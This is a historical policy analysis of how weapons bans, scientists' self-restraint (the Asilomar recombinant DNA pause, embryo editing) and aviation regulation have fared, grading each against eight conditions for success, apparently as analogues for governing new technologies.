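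Physical differences between chemical and biological weapons also affect verification. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that large-scale use of chemical weapons in a major conflict would take hundreds of tons of agent. Production on that scale leaves evidence such as tanks, waste and purchase records. Bacteria multiply, so a state can keep a small sample and grow a weapon from it later. Inspectors therefore cannot check stocks of germs against receipts as they do for plutonium.

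### The eight conditions from 1925 to 2001

| Condition | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Biological verification protocol, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Verifiability | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Available substitutes | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Separability | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
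| Low military value | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Industry support | No code | No code | Met | Not met |
| Great-power backing | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Expert agreement | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |

Explosives and, later, nuclear weapons count as substitutes because they were already in service and could do most of what gas or germs might do in war. Expert agreement is rated "not met" for 1925 because some scientists and officers argued that gas was more humane than high explosive.

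The Geneva Protocol gets a low grade for the Second World War, because fear of retaliation would probably have produced much the same restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention also gets a low grade, because the United States had given up its biological weapons before signing and the Soviet Union expanded its programme afterwards. The convention's verification protocol never took effect, so it gets no grade.

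The Chemical Weapons Convention gets a moderate grade as of 2026. The two countries with the largest stockpiles destroyed their declared chemical weapons under inspection, although Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, years before the treaty. The grade is not high because of the chemical attacks in Syria and the Novichok poisonings.

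## Bombing, submarines, landmines and blinding lasers

Gas was an awkward weapon that most armies disliked, so its history doesn't show whether states will give up a weapon they want. Governments wanted bombers and submarines, and the rules on both collapsed in the world wars. They cared far less about blinding lasers, and the ban on those has held since 1995. Landmines, which help a defending army, fall in between. Most states have given them up under a 1997 treaty, but five members, all bordering Russia, have now left it.

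### Bombing from the air

The balloon declaration of 1899 ran for only five years because delegates expected steerable airships to make bombing more accurate. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify its 1907 renewal (Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). France and Germany were among the leaders in aviation and expected to gain from it. Britain had refused to ratify the first declaration but supported the second, because aircraft threatened an island that relied on its navy.

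The 1907 conference also forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". This protected few large cities, since an attacker could claim that any town with troops or guns was defended. By 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. A commission of lawyers drafted stricter rules in 1923, but no government adopted them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing bombers, and critics replied that a state could use airliners instead.

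Germany bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam early in the Second World War but at first avoided bombing British cities. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to Hitler's fear that Britain would respond in kind. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and within two weeks Germany was bombing London on purpose.

British commanders also found they could not keep to military targets. Fighters shot down too many bombers by day, so the bombers flew at night, when crews could rarely find a factory. In August 1941 an official named David Butt compared photographs with crews' reports. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Britain had no other way to strike Germany directly, so in February 1942 the government told its bombers to focus on breaking German civilians' morale, which in practice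 meant aiming at built-up areas.

Later negotiators built on the early rules, but states did not agree on a treaty protecting civilians from air attack until 1977, more than thirty years after the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

### Submarines and merchant crews

Under the old law of naval war, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and could not sink it until the people on board were safe. A cruiser could do this because it was faster and better armed than the merchant ship, had room for prisoners and could spare sailors to take the captured ship into port.

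A submarine could follow almost none of these rules. On the surface, a single shell could pierce its hull, and it had no room for passengers beyond its crew of a few dozen. While the submarine waited for people to reach the lifeboats, the merchant ship could radio for help. In the First World War, Britain armed merchant ships and sent out decoys with hidden guns to ambush submarines that surfaced. A commander who obeyed the rules gave up surprise, his main protection.

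Germany loosened and tightened its submarine orders several times. In May 1915 a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing nearly 1,200 people, and American protests led Germany to restrict attacks. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff calculated that unrestricted attacks could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany began these attacks in February 1917, although its leaders knew that doing so would probably bring the United States into the war, which it did.

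Governments then restated the same rule. At the Washington conference of 1922, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed that a submarine unable to follow it must let the merchant ship go. His delegation had received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraint and 4,000 against, but the resulting treaty never took effect. At a conference in 1930, Britain asked for a complete ban on submarines. Japan and others refused, so the conference adopted the rule about crews instead, and a protocol of 1936 repeated it. Hays Parks, a military lawyer on whose work Watts draws, sees the rule as an attempt to make submarines useless after attempts to abolish them had failed.

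No major naval power kept the rule in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British liner *Laconia*, then surfaced to help the survivors and radioed its position. An American aircraft bombed the submarine with survivors on deck, and Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered his crews to stop rescuing people. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol but sentenced him to prison only on other charges.

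### Blinding lasers

In the 1970s Sweden proposed banning lasers that blind people. Other states feared that a ban would threaten the lasers armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, and they doubted that blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. Many governments regarded the weapon as science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) kept attention on the subject by holding expert meetings, and in early 1995 manufacturers advertised two lasers capable of blinding people. The US defence department, under pressure from campaigners, dropped its opposition to a ban that year and cancelled a research programme.

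States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army was known to have deployed such a weapon. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the unaided eye permanently. Lasers that destroy a tank's sights remain legal, as do rangefinders that blind someone by accident and dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban succeeded partly because dazzlers can put an enemy out of action, which is most of what an army would want from a blinding laser.

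By July 2024 the protocol on blinding lasers had 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. No army is known to have used the banned lasers in battle. It is less clear how much of this is due to the protocol. Watts cites a report that the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development in 1995, but their main purpose was apparently to disable optical equipment.

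### The landmine treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war ended. Armies lay mines mainly to slow attackers or steer them into defenders' fire, so that fewer troops can hold a long front. They laid hundreds of millions of mines in the Second World War.

In 1980 states agreed on rules for using mines, such as keeping records of minefields and limiting their use near civilians. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations formed in 1992, wanted a complete ban. It could not get one through the existing UN convention because a single state could block a new protocol. Talks under the convention in 1996 produced only stricter rules. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately. They agreed on a treaty in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December.

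Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though the clearance deadline can be extended. Mines designed to stop vehicles remain legal. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and both Koreas never joined. The US government had asked for an exception for Korea, where it considered mines essential to stopping an invasion.

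The treaty greatly reduced stockpiles. Ninety-four states have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 members report having no stockpile. These figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a summary of that year's Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report. Thirty-two states have cleared all their known minefields.

Casualties fell too, but have risen again. Watts cites estimates of more than 10,000 a year before the treaty took effect in 1999. The Monitor recorded fewer than 4,000 in 2013, 6,270 in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025. These figures include people hurt by other unexploded weapons and omit unreported casualties, so they only roughly measure the treaty's effect.

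About half of the people killed or hurt in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Myanmar both the army and its opponents lay mines, and in Syria refugees are returning to contaminated land. No state gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty until 2025, so European withdrawals cannot have contributed to the 2024 rise in casualties, although The Straits Times' *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) listed them among its causes.

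### States that have left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland and Poland had been the last EU states to join, both in 2012. Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in the same period, but none has an army comparable to Poland's.

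Ukraine is legally still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. President Zelensky announced a withdrawal in June 2025, but under the treaty a state at war cannot leave until the war ends. In July Ukraine said it would instead suspend the treaty's operation during the war, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch, a founder of the campaign to ban landmines, argues that this is unlawful because the treaty applies in wartime and has no provision for suspension. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some dropped from drones.

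Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. That 2008 treaty bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to explode and then endanger civilians much as mines do. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined, and both armies in Ukraine have used the weapons. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that it would be dangerous to renounce a weapon that Russia uses.

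Military value therefore depends on who holds the weapon and when. Most members of the treaty gave up mines when they expected no invasion, and the ones that left did so after Russia had invaded a neighbour and they thought they needed mines.

### Three explanations of why bans work

Watts sorts weapons by whether they resist or tolerate regulation. A weapon resists regulation if it is effective (especially against enemies that nothing else can reach), if armies have already deployed it widely, or if it threatens to upset the balance of power. It tolerates regulation if it causes wounds that field hospitals cannot easily treat, or if campaigners have made it notorious. Novelty, the sixth criterion, can count for or against regulation. Watts allows that politics can outweigh all six, and that a weapon may resist a ban but tolerate limits on its use. For example, incendiary weapons such as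 napalm reach soldiers in bunkers, and states agreed only to restrict their use near civilians.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof considers only bans and lists eight factors that affect whether they succeed, which Scharre and Lamberth summarise. The first four are whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether it strikes civilians and soldiers alike, how useful it is, and whether anything else can do the same job. The others are a narrow and clear rule, earlier rules on the weapon, public pressure, and how many states, and which ones, support the ban.

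Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists and reduce them to two questions. The first, which they call desirability, is whether states want the restriction. Each state weighs the weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political or social stability. It also weighs keeping the weapon against denying it to enemies.

The second question is feasibility, or whether the restriction can work in practice. For this, states must understand clearly what the rule forbids, be able to comply with it in combat and verify whether others comply, and secure the agreement of every state whose cooperation is necessary. Restrictions are most likely to succeed when desirability and feasibility are both high.

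Applied to the four weapons, their framework gives roughly the following picture.

| | Bombing of cities | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horribleness | High | High | High | High |
| Military value | High | High | Low | High for states that fear invasion |
| Clarity of the rule | Low | High | High | High |
| Ability to comply | Low | Low | High | High |
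| Ability to verify | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| States needed | Few | Few | Few | Many |

The submarine rule was clear, sinkings were hard to hide, and only a few navies mattered. It failed anyway, because submarines were valuable and crews could not follow the rule and still use them effectively. But Scharre and Lamberth give no weights for their factors. After a failure, an analyst can nearly always find one unfavourable factor, so it is easier to explain past cases with the framework than to predict new ones.

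### Complete bans and rules on use

Scharre and Lamberth also claim that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They count the bans on gas, exploding bullets and blinding lasers among the successes, and the rules on bombing and submarines as failures. They make an exception for the US-Soviet missile treaties, whose complicated rules involved only two parties and applied in peacetime. They also note that the landmine and cluster-munition treaties put their complications into the definitions.

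The bombing of London in August 1940 shows why a simple rule helps. Aircraft were allowed to attack some targets, so one navigational error was enough to end the restraint on bombing cities. A complete ban on gas avoids this risk because it leaves no permitted attacks that could hit a city by mistake.

But the comparison is biased against rules on use, because governments mostly resort to them when they will not accept a ban. The balloon declaration was a complete ban, and it lapsed once aircraft looked useful. Britain proposed abolishing submarines in 1930, and the United States proposed abolishing bombers in 1932. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on these weapons might have succeeded, but states rejected them when they were proposed. Complete bans may last longer simply because states accept them for weapons they don't much need.

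Landmines allow a fairer test of regulation against a ban, since both cover the same weapon. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted the 1996 rules on use but stayed out of the ban. *The case for regulating fully autonomous weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on those rules to argue that regulation is more likely than a ban to win compliance from the United States, China and Russia. But Russia is bound by the 1996 rules, and Human Rights Watch reports that its forces have nonetheless used drones to scatter mines in and around the city of Kherson. Although more of the great powers accepted the rules, the ban did more to change the behaviour of the states that accepted it.

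### Is military value read back from the outcome?

All three frameworks make military value central, but the argument becomes circular if a historian infers a weapon's value from the failure of the ban on it. Evidence from before the decision avoids this problem. In December 1916 the German navy calculated what unrestricted submarine attacks might achieve, and Germany's leaders accepted the risk of war with the United States to carry them out. An American army manual of 1985 called mines the most effective way to strengthen natural obstacles, but an ICRC study of 1996 questioned whether antipersonnel mines were worth the casualties and loss of flexibility they caused the armies laying them. Both documents predate the mine ban treaty, although the ICRC was campaigning for a ban by 1996.

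Early estimates can also be wrong. In 1907 nobody knew how effective bombing would become, so the refusal to renew the balloon declaration is evidence of governments' hopes for aircraft rather than of what aircraft could do. Those hopes are the right evidence for explaining a government's decision.

A prediction made in advance is an even better safeguard. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to weapons that select their own targets and judged a specific ban unlikely in the near future. No such ban followed in the next few years. This only weakly supports his criteria, because most proposed weapons bans fail, so a pessimist would have made the same prediction without the criteria.

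With these precautions, the link between a weapon's military value and the failure of efforts to ban it still holds, but it depends on the weapon's value to each state. Britain favoured bans on submarines and bombing from balloons because it expected those weapons to be effective against Britain.

### The eight conditions from 1907 to 1997

| Condition | Balloon declaration, 1907 | Submarine protocol, 1936 | Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 |
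|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Verifiability | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Available substitutes | Not met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Separability | Not met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Low military value | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Industry support | No code | No code | No code | Partly met |
| Great-power backing | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
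| Expert agreement | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

The balloon declaration is rated "partly met" for military value because several great powers were investing in aircraft in 1907, but none yet relied on them in its war plans. The submarine protocol fails on separability because lawful and unlawful attacks use the same vessel, crew and torpedo up to the moment of firing. The great powers accepted that protocol, but none enforced it. For landmines, industry support is only partial because some American component makers left the business under pressure while others refused.

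The balloon declaration and the submarine protocol both get a grade of none. The blinding-laser protocol gets a low grade. It would deserve a high one if it had caused the restraint of the past thirty years, but the only clear record of a cancelled programme comes from the United States, and armies had little need of the weapon.

The Mine Ban Treaty gets a moderate grade as of late 2026. Most of its members changed their behaviour, and the fact that they destroyed stocks to meet a legal deadline is good evidence that the treaty was the reason. Landmines still do a lot of harm, and the grade will fall if more states that feel threatened leave the treaty, as five already have.

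## Recombinant DNA, risky pathogens and embryo editing

Governments negotiated the weapons bans described so far, but scientists have sometimes held back their own experiments before any law required it. In 1974 molecular biologists paused part of their research on recombinant DNA because they feared creating new pathogens, and resumed it seven months later under safety rules. In 2015 scientists also appealed against altering the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies.

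### The call for a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned him to object that the virus made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson, who later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, describes these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

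Gene splicing soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Biologists who heard about the method at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974.

On 18 July 1974 the group published its answer, which asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strains did not already have. The second would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Biologists could continue to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids if they first weighed the risks carefully.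 Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that the group kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

The pause lasted until 27 February 1975. Grace concludes that everyone observed it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation reports the same of both academic and industrial laboratories in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), but his source is Berg himself. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so these claims can only mean that no violation came to light. Better evidence comes from Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who sent hundreds of colleagues a memorandum promising to stop experiments of the first type that he was already doing.

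### Four days at Asilomar

The group had also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next. It took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Most participants knew a lot about genes but little about infectious disease. After one panel presented strict and detailed proposals, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had experience of organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they probably had too little. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, won more support for "biological containment", which meant working with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. By the next morning, a few participants had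 designed such a virus on paper.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what courts might do to a scientist whose organism escaped. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the panel had warned the scientists that if they didn't take the lead in being careful, others would step in. Fredrickson thinks the warnings made the participants more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent that night drafting a statement.

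The next morning a large majority agreed to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 appeal but now wanted to resume work without such detailed restrictions. The vote may overstate the agreement. Grace cites a later history, based on the recollections of two leading gene-splicers, according to which the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some participants were afraid to vote as they thought.

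### Containment matched to risk

Berg and four co-organisers set out the result in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Each containment level included the precautions of the levels below it.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be slight | No eating or smoking in the laboratory; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
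| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | No sucking of liquids into pipettes by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Organisms that might cause significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; weakened bacteria or viruses |
| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened organisms |

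Some experiments remained off limits because no available laboratory seemed safe enough. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of an organism that could make a harmful product. Under the statement, precautions for all other experiments would be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved.

The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, and scientists who ignored them could lose NIH funding. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the guidelines.

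Sources disagree about why private companies followed the guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, federal agencies used their existing powers to compel the few private laboratories in the field to comply. Grace describes the companies' compliance as voluntary and attributes it largely to social pressure. Congress passed no new law, although members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979.

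The NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. No experiment with the strain had caused harm, and revised guidelines eased the requirements for such work from January 1979. By about 1982 local institutions were responsible for most of the remaining oversight. Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines instead of legislation partly because the NIH could revise them quickly.

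It is much harder to say whether the precautions prevented anything. The accidental dangers that worried scientists in 1974 turned out to be close to nonexistent, so the effectiveness score is undefined. Grace therefore asks what would have happened if the dangers had been real. The physical precautions would have helped, but the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. The value of the precautions would also have depended on the organism. Suppose something escapes about once a month and better containment halves the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the harm falls by half, but if it can destroy civilisation, the precautions delay the disaster by only about a month.

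### What the meeting left out

The organisers limited the agenda to the safety of experiments that scientists wanted to do soon. On the third day, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Bitter public disputes followed anyway, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, created its own committee to review experiments at the local universities.

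Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, goes further in the Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), where she suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of people around the world. According to another critical article from the anniversary year, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, the meeting's legacy is less its rules than the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

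Weapons were off the agenda too. The organisers expected the subject to cause alarm and said that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union, which sent a delegation to Asilomar, was then planning to use recombinant DNA in secret weapons work. One working group did warn of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. The omission left the most serious deliberate misuse outside the rules, though a longer discussion would hardly have stopped a secret state programme.

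The only mention of commercial use was a passing warning that large-scale applications might cause serious problems. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* notes that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, objected that a meeting about scientists' own current experiments could not deal with commercial ventures or misuse.

The participants also had a stake in the answer. Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

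Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore credit the narrow agenda for the meeting's success. One of the few non-scientists at the original meeting recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that participants at a reunion twenty-five years later agreed. They are probably right that 150 people could not have settled the ethics of genetic engineering in less than four days. But while experiments eventually answer questions about safety, they cannot settle whether anyone should use a technique at all. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the organisers of a 2025 anniversary summit chose a wider agenda, including biological weapons, and invited more than 300 people, among them social scientists, policymakers and artists.

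### Editing human embryos

By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place far more precisely than earlier methods. If scientists use it to edit an embryo that becomes a child, the change can pass to that child's descendants. In 2015 several scientists publicly called for a moratorium on heritable editing until there was agreement on how to do it safely and ethically.

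In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had broken the regulations of China's health and science ministries, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 2019, scientists again called for a global moratorium, under which each country would voluntarily refuse for a time to approve any clinical use of heritable editing. Many leading researchers shared their concerns but thought a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful. An international report by scientific academies in 2020 and a World Health Organization report in 2021 proposed ways to govern the technique but did not strictly recommend a moratorium. The academies' report set conditions that a country should meet before allowing a first clinical use. Vermeer notes that this report could be read as supporting a moratorium, since it found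 that meeting the conditions would take more research, although a country could eventually meet them.

Whether heritable editing could ever become acceptable, and for what purposes, remains an open question. In November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue about it in South Africa.

### Does one defector show that a norm failed?

Vermeer calls the births a failure of governance, which he defines as a widely condemned outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. By that definition, a single murder would show that laws against murder had failed. A better test compares the number of breaches with the number that would have occurred without the norm.

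Even a strong norm will produce a defector if enough people are able to break it. Suppose that each of n laboratories independently has a probability p of breaking the norm in a given period. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 laboratories and more than 99% with 500, even though expected compliance is 99% in both cases.

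How much a single violation of a norm matters depends on the harm it can cause. With a pathogen that spreads between people, one breach could cause the whole disaster, so a norm that restrains 99% of laboratories might achieve almost nothing. Editing an embryo puts the resulting child and its descendants at risk. That harm is serious, but restraint elsewhere still has benefits, so He Jiankui's work does not prove that the norm was useless.

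The norm was also weak in that other researchers knew what He Jiankui was doing and did not stop him. In 1971, by contrast, Pollack called Berg as soon as he heard of the planned experiment, and Berg listened. The Chinese authorities punished He only after the births, though the punishment does give others a reason to hold back.

### When scientists restrain themselves

The small size of the research community probably helped in 1974. The people who signed the appeal were among the best-known molecular biologists in the world, and most of the people who mattered in the field knew them. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that this made agreement easier and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. But the community was small only as a social circle. The Asilomar participants came from well over fifty institutions, and the new methods were so easy that many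 more institutions could have used them.

Funders mattered more for the later rules than for the pause. The NIH paid for most of the research and could make its guidelines a condition of every grant, while no funder enforced the 1974 appeal. Journals helped by publishing the warnings, and a scientist could not have gotten credit for a forbidden experiment without publishing it. A funder can also stop research on its own authority, as the US government did with a funding moratorium on gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, conclude from the history of the NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, though they note that interventions like the moratorium seem to show otherwise. A government moratorium is weak evidence either way, because it shows what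 scientists do when they lose their funding.

Scientists lost little by waiting in 1974. The pause delayed promising experiments, but it covered only part of the field, and scientists who expected their rivals to wait too had no reason to fear falling behind. The appeal promised a meeting early the next year, so everyone could see how the pause might end. The 2015 calls to pause embryo editing gave no such date and made resumption depend on an ethical agreement that might never come.

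This limits what we can conclude from the success of 1974. Grace doubts that the same scientists would have accepted an indefinite halt to much of their research if the risks had looked worse but remained uncertain. A significant minority at Asilomar believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

Commercial pressure was weak in 1975, when the technique had no practical applications. Berg believes that the prospect of profitable products later ended political interest in a ban. In Grace's account, however, companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Companies have less reason to accept a rule that forbids the product itself. Three-person IVF, which adds a donor's mitochondria to the parents' genes, suggests what may happen under such a rule. It is illegal in the United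 States, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it to foreign patients, according to Emma McDonald Kennedy's (2026) summary of an investigation by the medical news site STAT.

Scientists have also restrained themselves without a law requiring it. At Asilomar in 1975, the threat of legislation and lawsuits was enough, because the participants wanted to keep control of their own field. China had rules against He Jiankui's embryo editing, but they did not prevent it. The threat of outside control works best on people who value their professional standing and expect to be found out.

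### The eight conditions in 1974 and 2015

| Condition | Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Appeals on heritable embryo editing, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Not met | Not met |
| Verifiability | Partly met | Not met |
| Available substitutes | Not met | Partly met |
| Separability | Partly met | Partly met |
| Low military value | Partly met | Met |
| Industry support | No code | No code |
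| Great-power backing | Partly met | Partly met |
| Expert agreement | Partly met | Partly met |

Verifiability is rated lower for embryo editing because a clinic can earn money from a secret treatment, while a biologist gains little from a secret experiment. Embryo editing has a partial substitute, since parents who carry a genetic disease can often have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Industry support has no code because neither technique was on sale at the time.

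Scientists kept to the recombinant DNA pause even though it met none of the eight conditions in full. They most likely did so because it required little of them. It delayed a few types of experiment by a few months, and a meeting was already planned to end it.

The pause and the containment rules that replaced it get a high grade. Curtiss stopped experiments because of the appeal, and laboratories changed their procedures because of the rules. Little avoidable harm remained, but there was probably little to prevent, so the grade reflects how well scientists kept to the restrictions. The norm against heritable embryo editing gets a low grade for 2015 to 2021. One scientist broke it, and although it may have restrained many others, there is no clear record of anyone dropping a plan to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo because of the appeals.

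## Civil aviation and nuclear power plants

Regulators have licensed and inspected airliners and nuclear reactors for decades, whereas the pause on recombinant DNA lasted seven months. Most aircraft makers, airlines and power companies accept this supervision, although it is expensive for them. Their cooperation helps the rules work, but it also risks letting the firms steer the regulator.

### How an airliner gets and keeps its licence

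View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post, describes the three approvals an airliner needs from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate confirms that the factory can build copies that match it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, which mainly requires showing that the changes meet the rules.

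If a dangerous fault appears later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or alter every aircraft of that type by a deadline. An airline may not fly an aircraft that misses the deadline.

The FAA can order repairs only for faults it knows about. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the FAA since 1975, investigates accidents and can criticise the FAA's mistakes. It can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

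Near misses can reveal the same faults before anyone dies. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally does not punish an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

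The Chicago Convention of 1944 extends the system across borders. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets minimum standards, and members must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these were issued under rules that meet those standards. The organisation cannot fine anyone, but the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries with weak oversight, so airlines may lose their most valuable routes if their government neglects the standards.

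### How much safer flying has become

Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, including eight fatal ones that killed 394 people on board, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association (2026). That is about 0.21 fatal accidents per million flights. Single years vary a lot, so longer periods are a better guide. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025, a fall from about 0.29 to 0.18 per million.

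The earlier improvement was much larger. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill, reports that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991. Flights increased ten- to twentyfold over that period, so the accident rate per flight fell by a factor of about thirty or more.

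Nobody can say exactly how much regulation contributed to this fall. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and Boeing had its own reason to prevent crashes, since only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s. But regulators made some safety technology compulsory. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

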